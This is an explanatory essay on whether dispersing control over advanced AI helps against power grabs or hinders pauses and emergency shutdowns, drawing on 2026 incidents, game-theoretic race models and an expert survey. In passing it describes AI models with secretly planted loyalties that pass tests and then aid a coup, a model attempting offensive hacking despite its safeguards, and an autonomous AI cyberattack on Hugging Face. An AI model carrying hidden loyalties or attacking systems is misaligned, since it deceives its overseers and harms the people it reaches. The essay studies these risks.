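# Would dispersing control over advanced AI prevent coordinated responses to its risks?

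## What is dispersed, and what has to be coordinated

Control over advanced AI is the power to build, run or stop the most capable AI systems. That control is dispersed when several holders share it and none takes orders from another. A central authority is one body whose decision to stop or restrict AI binds every developer within its reach. People who favour dispersal mostly want to prevent capture, in which a person or small group uses control over AI to take or keep political power without effective checks. People who favour a central authority are mostly concerned with emergencies, when someone has to halt a training programme, withdraw a model or contain an attack before all the holders of control can agree. The two sides disagree about how much of its ability to respond to emergencies a society gives up when it disperses control to prevent capture.

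On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company disputed the danger, and later tested several weaker models and found that they could spot the same software flaws (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Whoever was right about the risk, one letter to one company was enough to take away a model that, by Anthropic's account, served hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

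In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, the file of trained parameters that lets anyone with enough hardware run or alter a model. British and American government testers examined the model before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), dated 23 July, reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The same day, the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already selling access.

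Kimi K3 was well short of the best US models at hacking, so the stakes were modest. But if the testers had found something much worse on 28 July, nobody could have repeated the June order. Moonshot, each provider and everyone who had downloaded the file would have had to agree to stop, or some government with power over each of them would have had to make them.

### Training a model and running it

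A developer trains a model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until it does well on its training data and tasks. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. Training requires compute (specialised chips and processing time on them), which analysts measure in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. He noted that the most capable systems take months to train and use a large part of a company's computing power during that time.

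Regulators have used compute as a proxy for danger because a company knows the size of a planned training run before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. The proxy is rough and has become less reliable. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the US company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one eighty-sixth as much. The two models score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability (147 and 148). Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, so the ratio could be well off, but a rule that began at 10²⁶ would probably have covered Grok 4 and missed Kimi K2.5. The number of projects near the frontier can therefore grow without many more companies being able to afford the largest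 runs.

Running a finished model is separate from training it. An operator loads the weights into the memory of a set of chips, and the model can then answer requests. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive but exceeds the roughly 1.13 terabytes of memory in a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on two such servers. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial service, according to the cloud company Northflank. Far more organisations can rent 16 or even 64 chips than can train a model of this size from scratch.

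A halt to all training would leave every finished model running. Switching a model off doesn't delete its weights, so whoever has them can load them again.

### Four things that can be dispersed

Dispersed control over AI can mean that many projects train the most capable models, that many parties hold a copy of the weights, that many parties can run those weights for large numbers of users, or that a decision needs the consent of many parties. These four don't always rise and fall together, though people often switch between them as if they did.

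Many AI projects can operate under a single regulator. Belfield describes a system in which companies notify the government before a frontier training run and, in time, may need its approval. The companies would still compete, each with its own staff, chips and models, but one office could refuse approval to any of them. Washington did something similar informally in June, when it decided who could use the newest models from two rival developers. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, while the government's order against Anthropic stood, it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

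The reverse is just as possible. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. If the founding agreement gave each member state a veto over any decision to halt, that single project could be harder to stop than five companies under one regulator. A private company whose board must vote unanimously to withdraw a model has the same problem on a smaller scale.

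The number of operators can also differ from the number of projects. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. It points out that even a merged project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, but warns that this arrangement would depend on policy and so be easier to reverse than real competition between projects. Fable 5 already reaches customers through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic's own services. Having several sales channels did not help anyone keep access in June, because all of them depended on one developer that had to obey the order.

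Copies of Kimi K3 spread faster than the capacity to serve it, because anyone with the disk space can hold the weights, while serving them to the public takes a cluster of expensive chips. The licence, which Willison quotes, gives Moonshot a little leverage over the larger operators. A business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Moonshot could sue a firm that broke this rule, but it couldn't switch off the firm's copy, and the licence won't stop someone who has a private copy and ignores its terms.

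These differences matter because the two sides of the dispute are counting different things. Rivals who can train and run models of similar strength obstruct a would-be ruler. A halt becomes difficult when many parties must consent to it, or when copies have spread to people whom no order will reach. A country could therefore have many developers and need the consent of very few parties to stop them, or have a single developer and be unable to enforce a halt because copies of its model have already spread.

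### Pause, shutdown and incident response

"Stopping AI" covers at least three jobs, and they call on different people.

A pause temporarily halts the training of more capable models. It depends on the frontier developers, meaning the companies or state projects that train the most capable models at the time, and on their compute suppliers. Belfield thought in 2024 that international rules could focus on five to ten large companies. Because a training run takes months, starting a pause a week late may make little difference, at least while progress stays near its usual rate. Sustaining the pause is harder, because each developer has to keep believing that its rivals have stopped too. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it. It involves the same companies, but they have to agree on a speed, and violations are harder to detect than violations of a pause.

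A shutdown stops systems that are already running, so it requires every operator to cooperate, not only the developers. With an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), that includes anyone with enough chips to run it. These parties have only days or hours to act, and nearly all of them have to comply, because a single remaining provider can keep serving everyone else's customers.

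Incident response means detecting, containing and repairing harm from an AI system, usually within hours or days. It may include shutting one system down, but much of the work falls to people who have no control over the model. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had to defend and clean up its servers itself, but it needed OpenAI to stop the models. The response did not require the agreement of the whole industry, but the two companies had to find each other quickly, which is harder when there are many possible culprits.

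### Who holds frontier AI in December 2026

A few US companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models that the public can use. Developers of open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured this lag on 3 December by finding how long ago a proprietary model had first reached each open model's score on a common index.

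| Model on 3 December 2026 | Developer | Weights published? | Score | Days behind the proprietary frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | No | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Yes | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Yes | 323 | 177 |

Other estimates put the followers further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lag for Chinese models at up to nine months and cited export controls on chips as one of the causes.

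All of these figures are imperfect measures of how far dangerous abilities have spread. Raschka compares models that the public can use, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. General ability can also be a poor guide to a particular skill. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. In the British and American tests, however, it failed on all 41 tasks to reach the most serious stage of a software attack, at which the attacker can run any program on the target machine. The best US models, with their safeguards turned off for the test, reached that stage on about 20. The gap in hacking ability may therefore have been much longer than three months.

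The lag also sets a deadline for coordinating a response. Raschka finds that several flagship open-weight releases came roughly two to six months after a proprietary model with an equal score. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, and open-weight developers keep up their pace, a model of similar general strength could be available for download two to six months later. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers no longer control a model after releasing its weights, though he thinks governments can still act at certain chokepoints.

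No single institution can bind all of these developers. The US government can give orders to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but it had no settled procedure for doing so when it lifted the June order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described an ad hoc system in which the government's role in vetting new models was still undecided. An order to Anthropic does not bind Moonshot, and Beijing has no comparable power over Anthropic. Belfield's proposals include an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to monitor national rules and make them consistent. He expected such institutions to take years or decades to build.

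### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about three conditions. The first is takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which determines how much time there is to bargain. The second is the number of actors, which depends on which of the four counts a person uses. The third is how far anyone can trust a central body with the power to stop AI.

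Both camps can already cite the June order in arguments about trust. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the order made AI users around the world lose confidence in the United States, and that reversing it would not easily win them back. Anthropic, which had just obeyed the order, said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a lawful process that is open, fair and grounded in technical facts. It said the order did not come from such a process.

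## How several independent holders guard against a seizure of power

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse them, and the prospect of refusal may deter someone from trying to seize power. A president who cancels an election still needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep the electricity on. In August 1991, when senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

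AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers weakens this check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument that power is spread out today partly because economies and states need human labour, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and citizens can vote. A general strike would put much less pressure on a government if power stations and tax offices could run without staff.

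The case for dispersal is that rival holders of AI could partly replace soldiers and officials as a check on anyone trying to seize power. A would-be ruler who no longer needs an army of people still needs very capable AI, so whoever controls that AI can refuse to help. If one company controls all of it, the ruler has to win over or replace one set of executives, but if five companies have comparable systems, the ruler may have to deal with all five, and any of them could warn the public or help the ruler's opponents. The companies would still be a weak substitute, because an army contains many thousands of people who might disobey, while only a handful of companies train frontier models.

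### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy.

A head of state or a general could replace human personnel with AI systems that obey only that leader, and could do so openly. The armed forces might buy autonomous weapons to save money or to match an adversary, and the supplier might train them to obey the chain of command, as the contract requires. If nobody has trained the weapons to refuse illegal orders, the person at the top of the chain can use them against the legislature.

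Hidden loyalties differ in that the buyer is also deceived. Someone inside an AI project trains a system to serve them secretly while behaving normally in every test. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass security checks and then carry out a coup after the army deploys them.

On the third route, a few people in an AI company or a government keep the most capable systems for themselves. They use these systems to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers until they have enough power to stage a coup.

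Rival holders are most useful against exclusive access, since a group cannot monopolise an ability that its competitors also have and sell. They also help against hidden loyalties. If an army buys a third of its drones from each of three suppliers, and an executive at one supplier has planted a hidden loyalty in its drones, that executive controls only a third of the drones and has to face the rest. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

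Competition among AI companies may do very little to stop a head of state who openly demands loyalty, because that leader commands all the government's drones, whichever company made them. Competition can even make a refusal easier to get around, because when one supplier turns down a contract on principle, the government can offer it to another. A refusal stops the government only if it can't manage without that company, or if every supplier builds in the same limits on what its systems will do.

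### What changes when several projects become one

Forethought compares having one Western AI project with having several, and identifies three ways merging them would concentrate power. Each is relevant to these routes to seizing power.

A merged project would have no competitors able to expose it. Employees of a rival company know how advanced models work and have a commercial reason to publicise anything suspicious in another company's models. After a merger, most of the people who could find a hidden loyalty in a model would work for the organisation that might be planting it.

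A merger would also reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI. Companies that compete for customers try to sell better systems sooner, to more people and for less money. Those customers include courts, newspapers, opposition parties and regional governments, which could use good AI to detect or resist a plot. A monopolist has much less reason to sell its best system and can keep it for internal use. Competition narrows the gap between internal and public systems but doesn't close it, since companies with rivals also keep some models private for a time.

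Forethought expects the US government to work closely with AI developers however many there are. But the government's attention is limited (there is only one President), so it would form closer ties with a single project than with any one of several. The project would gain access to the government's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other. A company that is nearly part of the government would find it hard to refuse the government's requests.

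Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, argues against a single dominant project mainly because of what great power does to the people who hold it. The essay is deliberately one-sided, and its title refers to the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner mastery over others and corrupts them. Cotton-Barratt argues that people and organisations behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't, and that somebody with enough power stops feeling those rewards and punishments. Subordinates also hide bad news, which distorts the powerful person's picture of the world. People who are willing to act somewhat unethically to gain power are also more likely to get it, and they may then convince themselves they were right.

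His second objection applies even to a benevolent project. If one organisation could overpower everybody else, they would all depend on its goodwill, as a slave does under a kind master. He would prefer a large international coalition to a single company or country, but he thinks it too would be partly illegitimate without citizens' consent, which would be hard to obtain during a fast takeoff.

Cotton-Barratt says that if there were several projects, the others could punish any project that behaved badly. They could also punish anyone who failed to join in, since each company might otherwise leave the unpleasant work to its competitors. Customers with strong AI of their own could demand good evidence that a developer's systems were not secretly loyal to the developer. But he accepts that dispersed development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards, which he calls a major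 worry.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay arguing that people should take dispersed AI futures more seriously, claims that if one organisation held ultimate power, people would compete intensely to run it, and ruthless people would have an advantage. A single organisation would also probably put less effort than a whole industry into attacking its own systems to find their flaws, so deception by those systems would be harder to catch. The essay adds that a credible attempt at permanent dominance might provoke rival powers to strike first, so the attempt to centralise could be dangerous even before the central project had abused its power.

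### The arithmetic of refusal

A simple calculation shows how much protection several holders could provide, and how easily they could lose it. Suppose that a seizure of power needs the cooperation of all of *k* holders, that each would agree with probability *p*, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them agree is then *p* multiplied by itself *k* times:

P(seizure) = *p*^*k*

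If a would-be ruler needs every holder to agree, and each independently has a 30% chance of agreeing, the would-be ruler succeeds 30% of the time with one holder, 2.7% with three and about 0.24% with five. The 30% is invented, but for any figure below 100%, the chance of success shrinks as holders are added.

The weak point is the word "independently". A government might be able to compel every company in its territory. One chip supplier might be able to cut off all of them, or their executives might share an ideology that makes the seizure look justified. Let *c* be the probability that something of this kind makes every holder agree at once. The rest of the time they decide independently, each agreeing with probability *q*. The formula becomes:

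P(seizure) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*k*

For a fair comparison, each holder's overall chance of agreeing should stay at 30%. If *c* is 10%, *q* has to be about 22%.

| Number of holders, all of whom must agree | Independent decisions | With a 10% chance of shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

The chance in the right-hand column never falls below 10%, however many holders there are. The first two extra holders provide nearly all of the available protection, and after that a society gains much more from reducing the shared pressure than from adding another company. If five companies in one country are exposed to the pressure, adding a sixth in the same position leaves the chance at 10%, while adding a holder whom the pressure can't reach, and who also agrees 30% of the time, lowers it to 3%.

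That last step assumes that the plotter needs the sixth holder's cooperation. A US president planning a coup would not need the consent of Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its model weights. Moonshot can still give the president's opponents a model that no American official can switch off. That strengthens resistance, but it is a different kind of protection from the one in the formula.

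The number of holders a plotter needs can matter more than the number that exist. Take five holders again, each independently willing to take part in a seizure with probability 30%. The chance that enough are willing is 0.24% if a seizure needs all five and 16% if it needs any three. If any one of them could seize power alone and the other four couldn't stop it, the chance is 83%, compared with 30% for a single holder. In that case dispersal has only added more people who might try. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists repeated takeover attempts by individual actors among the risks of a dispersed world.

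The formula leaves out some things that help the defenders. An executive who refuses can also go to the press, so every approach risks exposing the plot. It also leaves out things that help the plotter, who can replace an unwilling executive, offer a better bargain or wait and try again. Ten separate attempts, each with a 2.7% chance, would succeed at least once about 24% of the time. For the same reason that dispersal makes a plot harder, a good proposal, such as halting AI development, becomes less likely to pass with each additional holder who must agree.

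### One state, a private deal or a long lead

The June 2026 order gives some idea of how much pressure one government can put on rival companies. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and its competition with OpenAI did not stop the US government from deciding who could use either company's best models. The shared pressure seems to be strong for orders that look like ordinary government business.

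A coup would test AI companies differently from a disputed security order. Executives who comply with such an order might defy a president whom the courts had ruled against, and Anthropic was at least free to object in public. But that kind of defiance needs courts whose rulings still count. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies the constitutional ideas of separated powers and federalism to AI. It distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and treats some AI systems as social actors alongside the people, the state and businesses. Five rich AI companies may have a great deal of economic power and much influence over what people know, but the state keeps legal authority and command of the police and army, and adding a sixth company doesn't change that.

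Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also say that their checks assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, and they leave other political systems to separate work. China, for example, has several strong AI developers, but that is no reason to think they could restrain the Chinese government. Even in a democracy, rival companies would be a weaker check once a leader controlled the courts and the police, which is when people would need the check most.

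Companies can also defeat the check by colluding, without any government involvement. Cotton-Barratt concedes that a small number of projects might work together and become as dominant as a single project. The formula treats each holder's willingness as fixed, but a plotter can change it by offering a share of the power. A company that expects to lose a struggle might prefer a third of the power to none. Two or three companies can negotiate such a deal more easily than twenty, and keep it secret for longer. This is a reason to have more than three holders, even though the table shows little benefit from adding them.

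Rivals also offer no protection if one project gets far enough ahead. Whether a lead of about three months, like the one Raschka measured over open-weight models, would be enough for a plotter to seize power depends mostly on how fast AI is improving at the time. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that once AI systems do most AI research, the leading project might improve its models so quickly that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

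Forethought suggests several ways to prevent this. Outsiders could oversee how the leading project trains and uses its AI. The project could also be required to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one ("effective" compute also counts improvements in training methods). Forethought believes such measures, done well, could make the risk very low, though the leading project would still be hugely powerful.

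All of these remedies would have to be imposed on the most powerful AI company in the world, probably against its wishes. Rival companies can't force the leader to hand over its weights, so a government or some other central authority would have to do it before the leader became too powerful to compel. Keeping control dispersed may therefore require a central authority, which could also be captured.

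### Whether one project would be worse on balance

Forethought's best guess is that merging Western AI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. But it calls its comparison a rough research note. Its firmest conclusion is that the overall effect is very unclear, so anyone who feels sure that centralising would be good should be less confident.

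The guess depends on the supposed benefits of a merger being small. One project would mean less racing between Western companies, but Forethought thinks that regulation could deal with much of that racing anyway, and that China would probably speed up in response to a merger. A single project would also have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to spend on each, but it would be a more valuable target. Forethought, which admits it has no special expertise in security, expects that the US government could secure several projects well enough if it wanted to.

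Forethought lists ways in which several of these judgments could be wrong. Governments may fail to regulate racing between companies. China may lack the chips to respond to a merger, which would give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful. Somebody may design a single project with safeguards that prevent a coup, although Forethought had not seen a convincing design.

The most important judgment may be how to weigh a human dictatorship against a takeover by AI systems that nobody controls. Forethought put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover below 10%, a lower estimate than many people in the field give, and said it had not modelled the trade-off. A reader who thinks the chance is 50%, and that one careful project would reduce it substantially, could accept the whole argument about how rivals restrain a would-be ruler and still prefer a merger.

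Forethought also thinks that the quality of either arrangement matters much more than whether there is one project or several. In its example of a well-run arrangement with several projects, they would need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. Its objection to a single project is therefore compatible with a single authority that can stop all the projects. Rivals can supply outside experts and wider access without each being able to veto a halt.

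### How experts rated the danger

These arguments concern events that haven't happened, so there is no record of AI-enabled coups from which to calculate a rate. The survey by Saeri and colleagues at least shows how seriously specialists take the general danger. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

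The experts considered 24 risks from AI, but rated severity only for those they said they knew about. Eighty claimed expertise in the category called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to late 2030. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if governments and companies carried on as before, and at 11% if they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The category's average severity was 3.47 out of 5, just below the three highest-rated risks, which all scored 3.49.

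In a separate question, all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most, and 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

The 18% should not be read as the chance of an AI-enabled coup, because the definition shown to the experts refers to concentrated power and resources, unfairly distributed benefits and greater inequality, but not to seizing a government. A financial loss above $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in" also counted as catastrophic, but an authoritarian takeover was one level lower, under "severe", so a coup in one country might not have counted towards the 18%. The experts' reasons for their ratings of this category were also mostly economic. One pointed out that the ten largest companies made up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies,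 and another worried about big AI companies squeezing out start-ups.

The panel may also have been more worried than other informed people. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually concerned about them, and that in earlier studies subject experts often gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, and the researchers say that estimates for some risks, including power centralisation, are especially hard to check because historical cases are lacking. The researchers did not ask which remedies would work, so the survey can't show whether the experts favoured dispersal.

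The experts also rated "competitive dynamics", the danger that developers or states racing one another will release unsafe systems, which is the main risk that critics of dispersal have in mind. They gave it a severity of 3.49 and a 16.6% chance of catastrophe, making it about as dangerous as concentrated power. With cost-effective precautions, however, they put the chance of catastrophe at 7% for racing and 11% for concentrated power. They may have thought that governments could restrain competing companies more easily than they could break up power that was already concentrated. If so, that would be a reason to keep several projects and regulate them. But the two ratings came from different, possibly overlapping groups of fewer than a hundred people each, and Saeri and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their design why some risks fell further than others.

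## How the number of actors and the rule for deciding affect a pause

A pause can fail even when every developer would like all of them to stop. A developer that stops may lose to a rival that keeps going, and among many developers, at least one may believe that its next model is safe. Economists and philosophers have modelled both problems, and in most of the models, adding developers makes restraint harder. The exceptions depend on what the developers know about one another and on whose consent a pause needs.

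### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses how careful to be, from *s* = 0 (no precautions) to *s* = 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

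A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but as *e* rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But with *n* equal teams it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

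*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at *s* = 1 if *µ*/(*en*) is greater than 1.

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Each of the five teams is less likely to win, so carelessness does it less harm on average, but lowering its safety level improves its odds of winning by as much as it would with two teams.

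Every team would do better if all of them were careful. With five teams and full enmity, each has a 20% chance of building a safe AI if all take complete precautions, but a 4% chance in equilibrium. A team that took complete precautions alone would almost certainly lose to the other four. This is the simplest argument for an authority that can bind every developer.

Extra teams don't always add danger, though. A high *µ* means that skill decides the race and cutting corners gains a team very little. Once *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety, and adding a few more teams may not change that. Extra teams can even make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

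The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two sets of conditions:

| What each team knows | Risk-taking matters a lot (*µ* = 1, *e* = 1): two teams | Five teams | Skill matters most (*µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5): two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

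Knowing more about capabilities usually increases the danger, and teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know more. When teams can see everyone's capability, the leader takes fewer precautions if a rival is close behind. If enmity is low and skill matters little, however, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

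The bottom row probably describes today's leading developers best, because they can compare their public models on the same tests, although each can still hide its unreleased work. The percentages are only illustrations. In the model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot stop halfway, and the race ends when one of them builds the first AI.

### How the number of labs affects their speed

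*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast labs develop AI, which is what a pause would change. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. A lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

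A lab in this race will accept another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. With *N* labs, the minimum is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly an early finish improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second term reflects what a lab can take from its rivals by arriving first. With three labs, a month's delay has to lower the total hazard (the rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by 8.3 percentage points. A common rule that bound all three would keep slowing them until another month removed only 0.25 points, since the industry as a whole gains nothing when one lab takes the prize from another.

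| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The row for three racing labs is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that three labs would race at that speed. The other rows, which show how the outcome changes from there, also assume that an extra lab running at the same speed as the others adds no danger of its own. When Gan dropped that assumption and gave each lab a fixed hazard, labs sometimes slowed down as others joined, but the total danger still rose with each added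 lab, up to five.

Delay helps in this model because safety researchers keep learning while capabilities grow more slowly. If they learned nothing, a slower pace would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. Anyone who proposes a pause therefore has to explain what researchers will achieve during it.

One lab that slows down alone achieves far less than a rule that applies to every lab, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. There are also alternatives to merging the labs. If the prize no longer depended on who finished first, three independent labs would take 55 months to finish and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%. If the prize still depended on finishing first, but each lab had to take into account all the danger from its own research, the chance would be 33%.

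Gan also describes a form of dispersal that would end the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of advancing the shared frontier. They would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 fell far short of this ideal, because Moonshot published a finished model while its American rivals kept their best models private. Gan notes that in practice labs publish after a delay and keep some research to themselves, and that foreign competitors can read what domestic labs publish.

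*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about the number of actors in a different way. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Consolidation can improve welfare in some versions of the model, but so can limits on resources and ways for firms to commit to caution, both of which would leave several independent firms in place.

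### When competitors restrain themselves

Rivals can sometimes slow down without an outside authority. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analysed two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what this knowledge can handle, a disaster becomes possible, and it would end both firms' profits for good.

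If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In pacing, the leading firm advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety level, then waits until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Between these extremes, both patterns are stable, so the same two firms could race or pace under the same conditions, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing.

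Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. Teams in that paper choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival break the truce can start racing too, which makes breaking it less attractive. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and pacing becomes harder to sustain. A pause is a continuing arrangement, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits it better, although two firms can watch each other more easily than ten can.

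Forethought says that competition can also raise safety standards, but it is unsure whether this effect is larger than the pressure to lower them. Customers have a selfish reason to prefer an AI that does what they ask and doesn't cheat. When one developer finds a workable precaution, it also becomes harder for the others to tell regulators that the precaution is too expensive.

This incentive is strongest for faults that the customer notices. A bank will leave a supplier whose model corrupts its records, but it has much less reason to leave one whose model helps a stranger attack a hospital. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to release a product too early, to gain an advantage from moving first, or too late, because they wait to learn from a rival's experience. Rivals would learn much by waiting only if a model's dangers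 showed up gradually and visibly.

### Restraint between the United States and China

People who say a pause between rival powers is impossible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this. The alternative is a stag hunt, in which each side does best if both hold back but would rather race than hold back alone.

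The disagreement is about what a country would gain by winning. Suppose that each side's results look like this:

| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain ourselves | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

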